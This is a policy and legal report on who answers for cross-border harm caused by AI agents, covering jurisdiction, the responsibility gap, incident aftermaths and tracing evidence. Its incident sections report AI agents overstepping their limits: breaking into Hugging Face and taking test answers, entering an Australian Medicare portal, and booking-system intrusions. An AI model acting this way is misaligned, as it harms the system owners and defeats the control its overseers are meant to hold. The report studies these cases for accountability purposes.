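# Cross-border accountability for harm caused by AI agents

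## What is cross-border harm by an AI agent, and who could answer for it?

Cross-border harm by an AI agent is harm in one country caused by the actions of an AI system that was built, deployed or run in another. Most of the legal questions it raises are old, such as who caused the damage, who should pay and which court may decide. The usual answers assume that a court can identify the conduct of a person or company and the place where it happened, but both can be hard to identify when an AI agent is involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines cross-border harm broadly, as harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. Under this definition, an injury in a single town counts if the system that caused it came from abroad.

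### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Other definitions exist, and none is generally accepted. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists common features instead, namely some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, is stricter and requires a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that keeps a memory across interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools and may act without approval at each step.

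*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, so it needed a test that a real product could pass or fail. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions.

A chatbot fails that test because it only produces text. It usually causes harm only when a person acts on that text, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website itself.

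An AI agent's model chooses its steps as it works, based on the goal and what it encounters, whereas ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote. A payroll program also acts every month without asking anyone, but a wrong payment can be traced to a faulty line of code or a wrong entry.

How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Action-space means the systems the agent can reach and what its permissions allow it to do there. Autonomy means how far it decides its own course of action. A highly autonomous agent with read-only access to one database can do little to a stranger, but the same agent with a browser and a command line can try to access almost any machine on the internet. The distinction matters for accountability because the deployer usually has much control over permissions, while the developer shapes much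 of the model's behavior.

### The people behind the agent

Four parties recur in nearly every case. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The user gives it a task, and is often the deployer. The host operates the servers the agent runs on. Supply chains can be longer. IMDA also lists platform providers and the makers of the tools that agents call, and points out that one organisation may fill several roles.

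These parties can be in different countries. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 21 came from US companies, five from Chinese companies, and four from companies registered in places such as Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. The sample favours large firms and popular products, so smaller agents may come from a wider spread of countries. Apart from the Chinese developers and the leading US laboratories, most developers relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a European agent is likely to use an American model. Customers can be anywhere, and they can rent servers in another country within minutes.

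The parties involved in an AI agent are scattered, and so is knowledge about it. Staufer and colleagues describe a platform from the software company HubSpot on which businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot and the business each control part of the finished agent, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use the business will make of the platform, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

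### An example case

In a hypothetical case, a US company builds a model, and a firm in Singapore deploys it as an IT agent on servers in Ireland. Without instructions to do so, the agent enters and disables the booking system of a clinic chain in Germany. The clinics lose 2 million euros in revenue and pay 300,000 euros for repairs. One patient is injured because treatment comes too late.

The Singapore firm is both deployer and user, since it sets the agent's tasks. A home state is one from whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, someone develops, deploys or runs the agent, so the United States, Singapore and Ireland could all qualify. Germany is the injured state. The victims are the clinic chain and the patient, and the losses are lost income, a repair bill and bodily harm. Legal systems often treat these kinds of loss differently, so the patient's claim might succeed and the clinics'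 claim fail, or the reverse.

The words "without instructions" matter because they rule out two easier cases and leave one in which nobody wanted the result. If the firm had told its agent to break in, this would be ordinary hacking with an unusual tool. If an outsider had planted commands in a web page that the agent read (a "prompt injection"), there would be another culprit, possibly in a fifth country.

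### Four routes to accountability

The agent itself cannot answer for the harm. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI system has no legal personhood, cannot act in the legal sense and has no guilty mind, and that current law classes it as software or property. It also has no assets from which to pay a patient. Krook considers making agents themselves criminally responsible but rejects the idea as impractical.

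The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, takes the same starting point. Under the Act, the "provider" (roughly, the developer) and the "deployer" are always a human being, a legal person such as a company, a public authority or some other body, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Only a person, a company or a state can answer for the clinics' losses, and there are four ways to try to hold one accountable.

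| Route | Who brings it | Against whom | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private claim | The victim | Developer, deployer, user or host | Compensation |
| Regulator's order | A public authority | A company or person subject to its rules | A fine, or an order to change or withdraw the system |
| Prosecution | A state's prosecutors | A person and, in many countries, a company | Punishment |
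| Claim between states | The injured state | Another state, usually a home state | An end to the breach, and reparation |

One incident can trigger all four routes, and success on one may not help anyone pursuing another. A fine normally goes to the state and does not compensate the clinics. A prosecutor must usually show what the accused knew or intended, which is difficult when nobody intended the harm.

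A regulator may be able to act before any victim comes forward, and against companies abroad. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the output of their system "is used in the Union". It is not obvious whether a break-in that nobody ordered counts as a "use" of output.

Liability is a duty under private law to compensate a victim, while state responsibility is the set of legal consequences a state faces for breaching international law. A company can be liable to the victim even if no state has broken international law, and a state does not become responsible merely because a company in its territory caused damage abroad.

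Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states that international law does not bind companies and that the acts of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own act. The claim about attribution is too broad for an agent deployed by a government ministry, but it fits the example, in which every actor is private. Germany would have to show that one of the home states broke a duty of its own, perhaps a duty to take reasonable care over what happens under its jurisdiction. A state in breach must end the breach and repair the harm, but no central authority exists to make it do so.

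### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Each route also needs a state with the power to act, called jurisdiction, which lawyers divide into three kinds. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the following definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply.

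The division matters because the limits differ. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, set out the position they had reached as the Restatement's reporters on the subject:

- To make rules, a state needs a "genuine connection" with the matter. Usually this is territory, effects felt on its territory, the nationality of the wrongdoer or the victim, a threat to the state's own security, or one of the few crimes that every state may punish.
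- To decide a case, a state faces hardly any limit in customary international law (the law that grows out of what states generally do from a sense of obligation), apart from immunities such as the one that shields foreign states from suit.
- To enforce, a state must stay on its own territory.

In the clinic case, the first rule gives too many countries a possible claim to regulate some part of what happened. The effects were felt in Germany, the two companies are based in the United States and Singapore, and the servers are in Ireland. But the third rule prevents German officials from seizing a bank account in Singapore or removing a server from Dublin on their own authority, however strong Germany's case.

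Ryngaert disputes parts of this view. He argues that some territorial links are too weak to count as genuine, and asks whether a dollar payment gives the United States a real connection merely because it clears through a US bank account. One could ask the same about an agent whose only link to Ireland is that it runs on servers there. He also thinks that customary law at least potentially restrains courts.

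This second dispute matters less to a victim than whether other states will enforce the judgment. French courts may hear a case simply because the plaintiff is French. Dodge and colleagues point out that other states don't object to this as unlawful but decline to enforce the resulting judgments, so a court can be free to decide a case and still produce a ruling that has no effect abroad.

### The responsibility gap

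The philosophical question underlying these legal ones is whether anyone deserves to be held responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody does when the harm is caused by one of a growing class of machines.

He argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can tell from the operating instructions who had control. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, which no one expects a candle to do, the manufacturer is responsible.

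Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and no human operator was directing it. A responsibility gap exists when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

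Krook applies the argument to present-day agents. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do for a particular user, and neither can the user, despite having written the prompt. Krook also raises the problem of "many hands", familiar from corporate scandals, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no one person stands out as responsible.

The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, yet private law sometimes makes people pay without fault, under strict liability. Tran looks to nuclear power for a model of this. People may also have had control at an earlier stage. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The Singapore firm chose to deploy the agent, and somebody decided what the agent could access, even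 though the firm did not choose to disable a booking system. The gap is widest in criminal law, where serious offences generally require a guilty mind.

A border makes the problem worse, partly for a reason Matthias identified. He wrote that autonomous agents cut the "spatial link" between maker and product and act beyond the maker's "observation horizon", so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. In the clinic case, the US company may not know that anything has happened. The Singapore firm may hold logs of what the agent did, and the clinics see a failed booking system and perhaps a network address in Ireland. Nobody has all the information, and no one state can compel all of them to hand over what they have.

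Borders add a different gap from the one Matthias describes, in which no responsible person exists. In a cross-border case there may well be a responsible person, but in a country whose courts will not hear the claim or will not enforce another country's judgment. Tran concludes that liability law confined to national territory will prove increasingly inadequate, and also points to unequal courts and differing standards of compensation. Tran's paper is conceptual, and the one individual dispute it describes, an Australian mayor's threatened defamation claim against OpenAI, did not go ahead, so the paper gives little idea of how often victims go uncompensated.

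The two gaps also call for different remedies. A law that made developers pay without proof of fault would largely close the first, at least for compensation, but it would not help with the second if the developer kept all its assets in a country that refused to enforce the judgment.

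## What has happened after real incidents?

The clinic case is invented, but real AI agents have broken into other people's systems without being told to. By early December 2026, the companies behind them had faced investigations, one known lawsuit and a parliamentary hearing, and OpenAI had apologised more than once. No court appears to have ordered anyone to compensate a victim, at home or abroad.

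### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took answers to the test. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then said on 21 July that the models were its own.

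In that statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. The company had run the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products, to measure the limits of what the models could do. The models had also entered four accounts on four other online services, two of which played no part in the attack. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, counts four victims in total, but OpenAI lists those four accounts in addition to Hugging Face.

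In theory, responsibility is easy to assign in this case because OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the test in its own research environment. It was developer, deployer and user at once, so the blame does not have to be divided among a chain of companies. The case was also mostly within the United States. OpenAI is in San Francisco and Hugging Face has its head office in New York, though Hugging Face's founders are French and it has a large office in Paris. Other parts of the incident may have crossed a border, but OpenAI's statement does not give the location of the affected servers or the owners of the four accounts.

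Even so, Hugging Face did not sue. Its head, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported that his company would not take legal action for the time being. La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026) reported his explanation that a start-up of 200 people had neither the money nor the time. He may have had other reasons too, since Hugging Face was by then investigating the break-in with OpenAI, which had accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's cyber tools.

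Hugging Face found a lawsuit too expensive even though the culprit was in the same country and had admitted the facts, which is discouraging for foreign victims. The German clinics would have to sue in California or Singapore, or sue at home and hope that another country enforced the judgment. However, they would have 2.3 million euros at stake, and Delangue did not say how much a claim by Hugging Face might be worth.

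### Investigations and a bill

Public authorities were quicker to act. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, and counterparts from 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve all records of the incident and calling on it to halt its internal hacking tests. Later that month Marshall issued a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence. Kanchwala reports that Marshall wants to find out whether OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" broke Alabama's consumer-protection law. That law is an awkward fit for the case, because consumer-protection laws mostly concern how a business treats its customers, and Hugging Face did not suffer the break-in as a customer of OpenAI.

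OpenAI has given the relevant authorities a technical report and published it, as it told reporters it would. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may reassure customers, but it also lets a regulator or plaintiff argue that OpenAI had a precaution that worked and chose to run the test without it.

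In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of the danger. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill's duty to report incidents is much narrower. It covers a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

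The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about security incidents in their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The request is the clearest cross-border element in the aftermath. It does not depend on where the damage occurred, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, as both companies do.

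It is less clear whether the Act covers this event. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies, and the AI Office could answer that the test became "real-world" once the models were on another company's servers. A request for information is an early step, well short of a finding or a fine, and does not settle the question.

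### The lawsuit in California

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. This appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

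LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing computers without permission. It brings the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice.

OpenAI's agents did not break into LASST's own computers, so LASST bases its standing, the right to bring the case, on having had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI can still dispute it by arguing that warning about dangerous technology is already part of LASST's normal work.

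LASST wants an order that bars OpenAI, including the agents it builds, from accessing computer systems without authorisation. It does not ask for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. So even if LASST won everything it asked for, neither Hugging Face nor anyone else whose systems the agents entered would receive any money.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law passed in 2025 that prevents companies from defending themselves against civil claims by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defense based on something like Matthias's responsibility gap. LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, which may be hard because nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the models to do so.

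OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have become public by early December.

To show that the agents are likely to break out again, LASST lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. A court order would bind OpenAI in California wherever its agents' next target was, so it could give some protection to a foreign victim that took no part in the case.

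### The Australian government websites

The Australian intrusions are the clearest known example of unintended harm across a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was again the developer, deployer and user, but this time the victim was a public body in another country.

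The direct damage was small. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI's models also reached other Australian government sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth site.

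What angered Canberra was the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** the agent enters the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of past tests and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI sends an email to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, provides for security tips from the public.
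- **11 September:** the agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms that the weakness is real.

The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until another nine days after OpenAI's email, so OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. The injured state went more than 80 days without knowing that a foreign company's agent had been inside its systems, and the company knew for about four weeks of that time.

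Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had no quick legal remedy, but he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Combs (2026) ran on 24 September under the headline *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*. The government's inquiry was to examine whether it could bring criminal charges.

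Those consequences have not followed. In November the Guardian reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

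OpenAI did accept a softer kind of accountability. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the access and for how it had responded, and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. OpenAI gave something up by taking these steps, but it chose them itself, and a company with less of a reputation to protect might have offered nothing.

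The government's proposals suggest where it thinks the law fell short. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review. One is that ministers consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is that officials explore a new "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Such an offence would let prosecutors examine the company's precautions without having to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke made the same point, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

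Neither proposal is law yet. The government plans a bill for 2027 and a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines will be enough against companies this rich, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

The border seems to have mattered less than one might expect. On the public record, the Australian government did not ask the United States to extradite anyone, and OpenAI did not challenge the government's authority. The known obstacles were late notice and doubt about whether any offence existed, and both would have arisen even if OpenAI had been in Sydney. The border might have mattered much more with a company that denied the facts or ignored the committee.

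### A fitness class, and incidents at other laboratories

Another Australian case had much lower stakes. A user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took another customer's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Unlike in the OpenAI cases, a member of the public gave the agent its task, so a court could have to divide responsibility between him and the companies that supplied the agent and its model.

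Nobody seems to have asked a court to do so, and Axios mentions no claim or investigation. The user, the booking system and the customer who lost the place were all apparently in Australia. Axios does not name the developer, but Staufer and colleagues found that most agents outside China run on American models, so a foreign company may well have been involved. Even so, losing a place in a fitness class is too small a harm to justify an international lawsuit.

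Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI had misbehaved on its own. La Télé mentions them only briefly and calls the LASST case the first known proceeding over any of these episodes, so apart from the AI Office's questions to Anthropic, there is little sign of legal consequences. Australia's parliamentary committee heard from Anthropic, whose review of its own transcripts found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, Bot Mutiny reports. Australian authorities cannot easily check those transcripts.

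### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the oldest and most clearly international case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model as an agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It named no victims in its public report and gave little technical evidence that outsiders could check, so they largely have to trust the company about the link to the Chinese state.

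Here the operators chose the targets and wanted the result, so they are obvious candidates for blame and there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But they would be hard to prosecute, because prosecutors in a victim's country would need to identify individuals who are probably in China and persuade China to hand them over. A claim against China would depend on whether the group's acts count as the state's own.

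Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. As the model's supplier, it could cut off a user in another country without a court order, which no victim or foreign prosecutor could do. But closing an account does not compensate victims, and the operators could move to another model.

### The cases side by side

| Incident | Developer | Deployer | Victim | Who acted, and under what law | Result by early December 2026 |
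|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, US | Hugging Face, US | Alabama's attorney general, under consumer-protection law | Subpoena |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, US | Hugging Face, US | LASST, under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws | Suit filed, no known ruling |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, US | Hugging Face, US | EU AI Office, which supervises models under the AI Act | Request for information |
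| Government websites | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, US | Public bodies, Australia | Australia's government and parliament, through a review and an inquiry | Apologies, promised funding, no criminal penalties, new law planned |
| Fitness booking | Not named | A user, Australia | A booking system and a customer, Australia | Nobody, as far as is known | None known |
| Other laboratories' incidents | Anthropic, Google and Meta, US | Anthropic in its own tests, others unclear | Unclear | EU AI Office, to Anthropic only | Request for information |
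| Espionage campaign | Anthropic, US | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations worldwide | Anthropic, as supplier of the model | Accounts banned, victims and authorities informed |

Only the Australian government intrusions and the espionage campaign certainly involved harm across a border, and neither has led to a public court case. They therefore don't show whether a court would hear a claim from a foreign victim of an AI agent, which country's law it would apply, or whether another country would enforce the judgment.

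The sample is also skewed towards large American laboratories that search their own records and admit what they find. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI went back through what it called "billions" of test and training runs. A small firm that rents an agent may keep few logs and have no reason to look. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm abroad, and they probably make developers look more forthcoming than they generally are.

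The lack of compensation also isn't good evidence that the law denies it. People do sue AI companies over serious injuries. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI that allege wrongful death, mental distress or similar harm from ChatGPT. But most agent incidents so far have caused little harm that a victim could value in money, and the one company known to have suffered a major break-in by an undirected agent decided not to claim compensation.

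## How is the harmful act traced to a person, and the evidence obtained abroad?

In the incidents of 2026, victims and authorities rarely had to find out who was responsible, because OpenAI searched its own records and came forward. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further lawsuit, which the State of California filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged attacks. California also knew whom to sue. The German clinics in the invented case, however, have little more than a network address in Ireland to help them identify who is responsible.

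Tracing a harmful act requires proving three links: from the harm to an agent, from the agent to an account, and from the account to a person or company. Each link needs different records, and different companies hold them, often in different countries.

### The records behind each link

The clinics already have some of the evidence. Their firewall and server logs show when someone logged in, from which network address, and what the intruder changed. The logs may not show whether the intruder was an AI agent, a person or an ordinary script.

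To settle that, an investigator has to compare the clinics' logs with the agent's activity log, which lists the commands it ran and the tools it used. The link is strong if a command in the agent's log matches a change to the booking system in the clinics' logs, and the times agree to the second. The deployer usually holds the activity log, and the developer may have a copy of whatever passed through its model.

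*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that a network address alone may not reliably identify a single agent, and suggests that investigators could also use the access tokens and keys that software presents to online services. But if an agent breaks in with a stolen password, investigators may trace the act to the password's owner.

To trace the agent to an account, investigators need either the host's record of who was renting the server at that minute or the developer's record of whose API key sent requests to the model. Payment details, identity checks and company registers then connect the account to a person or company, unless someone opened the account under a false name. For a compensation claim, identifying the Singapore firm can be enough, but a prosecutor may need to know which employee set the agent's permissions.

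The company with the best records often has the most to lose from them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability, and so would prefer their agents to be hard to trace.

### Why agents are harder to trace

Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the AI agent that approved the arrangement.

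A model's name does not identify the person using it. Thousands of customers may be running the same model at the same moment, and an attacker can copy another system's name into a request (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, argues that investigators need to identify an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with one system.

Agents from several companies may also work on the same task. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent divides a job among agents that other companies built. The coordinating agent chooses the others while it works, and usually nobody logs what they send each other, so the deployer may not know which agents worked on the job.

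Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that an agent's decision may not be traceable to any particular human. But the clinics don't need to trace every decision to a person if they can find whoever ran the coordinating agent, and Burgess holds the owner of an agent ultimately responsible for it.

If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run it, the developer has no customer account to look up and no log of requests. If the model runs on a computer in someone's home, there is no hosting company either, and the only activity log may be on the suspect's own disk. An internet provider might still be able to match the network address to a subscriber.

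### Identifiers, registered owners, logs and customer checks

Chan and colleagues would give each instance of an AI agent an ID, made up of a unique identifier and information such as the deployer's name, past incidents and links to any agent that created the instance. In their example, a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, get a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

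Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have done this by tracing network addresses, but more slowly. People can also lend or steal IDs, or run agents without them. Because a stolen ID could lead the police to an innocent user, Chan and colleagues think investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They recommend only limited trials of IDs for now.

An agent ID would probably have done little to help the clinics, because an agent that breaks into a booking system bypasses the point where someone would ask for its ID. A telephone company, by contrast, can refuse to connect an agent that doesn't present one.

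Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, for example to inspect network settings without changing them. Every official action would carry a digital signature that an investigator could trace to the A-corp and its owners, regardless of how many copies of an agent had been running or how briefly they had existed.

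This would work well for contracts and payments, where the other side can insist on a signature. A break-in doesn't require a signature, so the trail may end before the harmful act. The owner could also be in a country that won't cooperate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. They would make compliance a condition of access to things agents need, such as American markets and computing power, to stop A-corps from settling wherever regulation is weakest.

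Blycha and colleagues also want a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Compulsory activity logs would be more useful after a break-in, because they would record what the agent did even if nobody had asked it to identify itself. Srinivasan would require a record of every hand-off between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for records that reveal any tampering and for a named human owner for each agent. It links both to the record-keeping rules in Article 12 of the AI Act, but those rules apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary IT agent would probably not count as one. The logs would also be of little use to the German police unless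 they could obtain them from Singapore.

Customer checks by cloud providers would help trace some agents that carry no ID, including open-weight models on rented servers. The conference abstract *From Compute to Coercion* notes that these providers can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access, and proposes that states regulate them in proportion to the risk. Users could still avoid the checks by renting through a front company, choosing a provider in a country without such rules, or running the agent on their own computer. Customer checks may still be the most valuable of the four proposals for the clinics, because the host's customer file connects the Irish address to the Singapore firm.

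### How the police get evidence from abroad

German police have no enforcement powers abroad, so they have traditionally relied on mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another for help with evidence in a criminal case. The other state's authorities check the request against their own law, obtain the data from the company and send it back. When the European Commission proposed faster rules in 2018, it said this process took ten months on average.

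Prosecutors and judges still complain about delays. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) includes a survey of EU judicial authorities about their work in 2024. Asked for their three main problems with requests to countries outside the Union, 73% named the length of the procedure, 37% partial replies, and 33% the short time for which companies keep data, if they keep it at all. Slow procedures and short retention periods compound each other, because a company may delete a log before the request for it arrives.

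Asking the company directly is often quicker, but it depends on the company's cooperation. In a sample of about 303,000 such cross-border requests made by EU authorities in 2024, 76% succeeded. But Google and Meta received 82% of those requests, so the figure is weak evidence of how an AI developer or a small host would respond.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has given the police a compulsory version of the direct request. According to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, an authority in one member state can send an order straight to a company's office or legal representative in another. The company must produce the data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency, wherever it stores the data. The authority can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Fines for failing to comply can reach 2% of worldwide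 turnover.

The Regulation covers communication services, internet address and domain name services, and services that store or process data for their users. These include many cloud hosts and online software services, according to Judge-Raza's *EU e-Evidence* (2026). A company that sells access to an AI model could plausibly be covered too, but the definition does not mention AI models. When the Regulation took effect, fewer than half of the member states had passed the national laws they needed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*. Ireland, where many large American providers were expected to appoint their representatives, had passed its laws in July.

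American companies may be unable to obey even a valid European order, because US law generally forbids them to give the content of communications to foreign governments. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, allows exceptions under agreements between the United States and partner countries, whose authorities can then send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU had none in August 2026, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy urged both sides to negotiate one. The Act also lets American authorities demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if the data is on a server in Dublin.

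Judge-Raza points out that an order to preserve data causes less difficulty, because it doesn't require the company to disclose anything. It is also unclear how far the American ban applies to agents, since a court would have to decide whether the exchanges between an agent and its model are "communications".

Outside the EU, the most ambitious attempt at direct requests is the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. It allows direct requests for domain registration data and subscriber data (roughly, who holds an account), and provides for faster cooperation between governments on traffic data, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence*. Europol and Eurojust note that the protocol lacks binding deadlines and strong enforcement comparable to the EU's.

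Few countries have ratified the Protocol so far. The Convention had 82 parties by May 2026 (CADE, *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*, 2026), but in April Costa Rica had become only the fourth state to ratify the Protocol (Council of Europe, *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*, 2026). Europol and Eurojust expected the Protocol to take effect in August.

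### How a private claimant gets evidence from abroad

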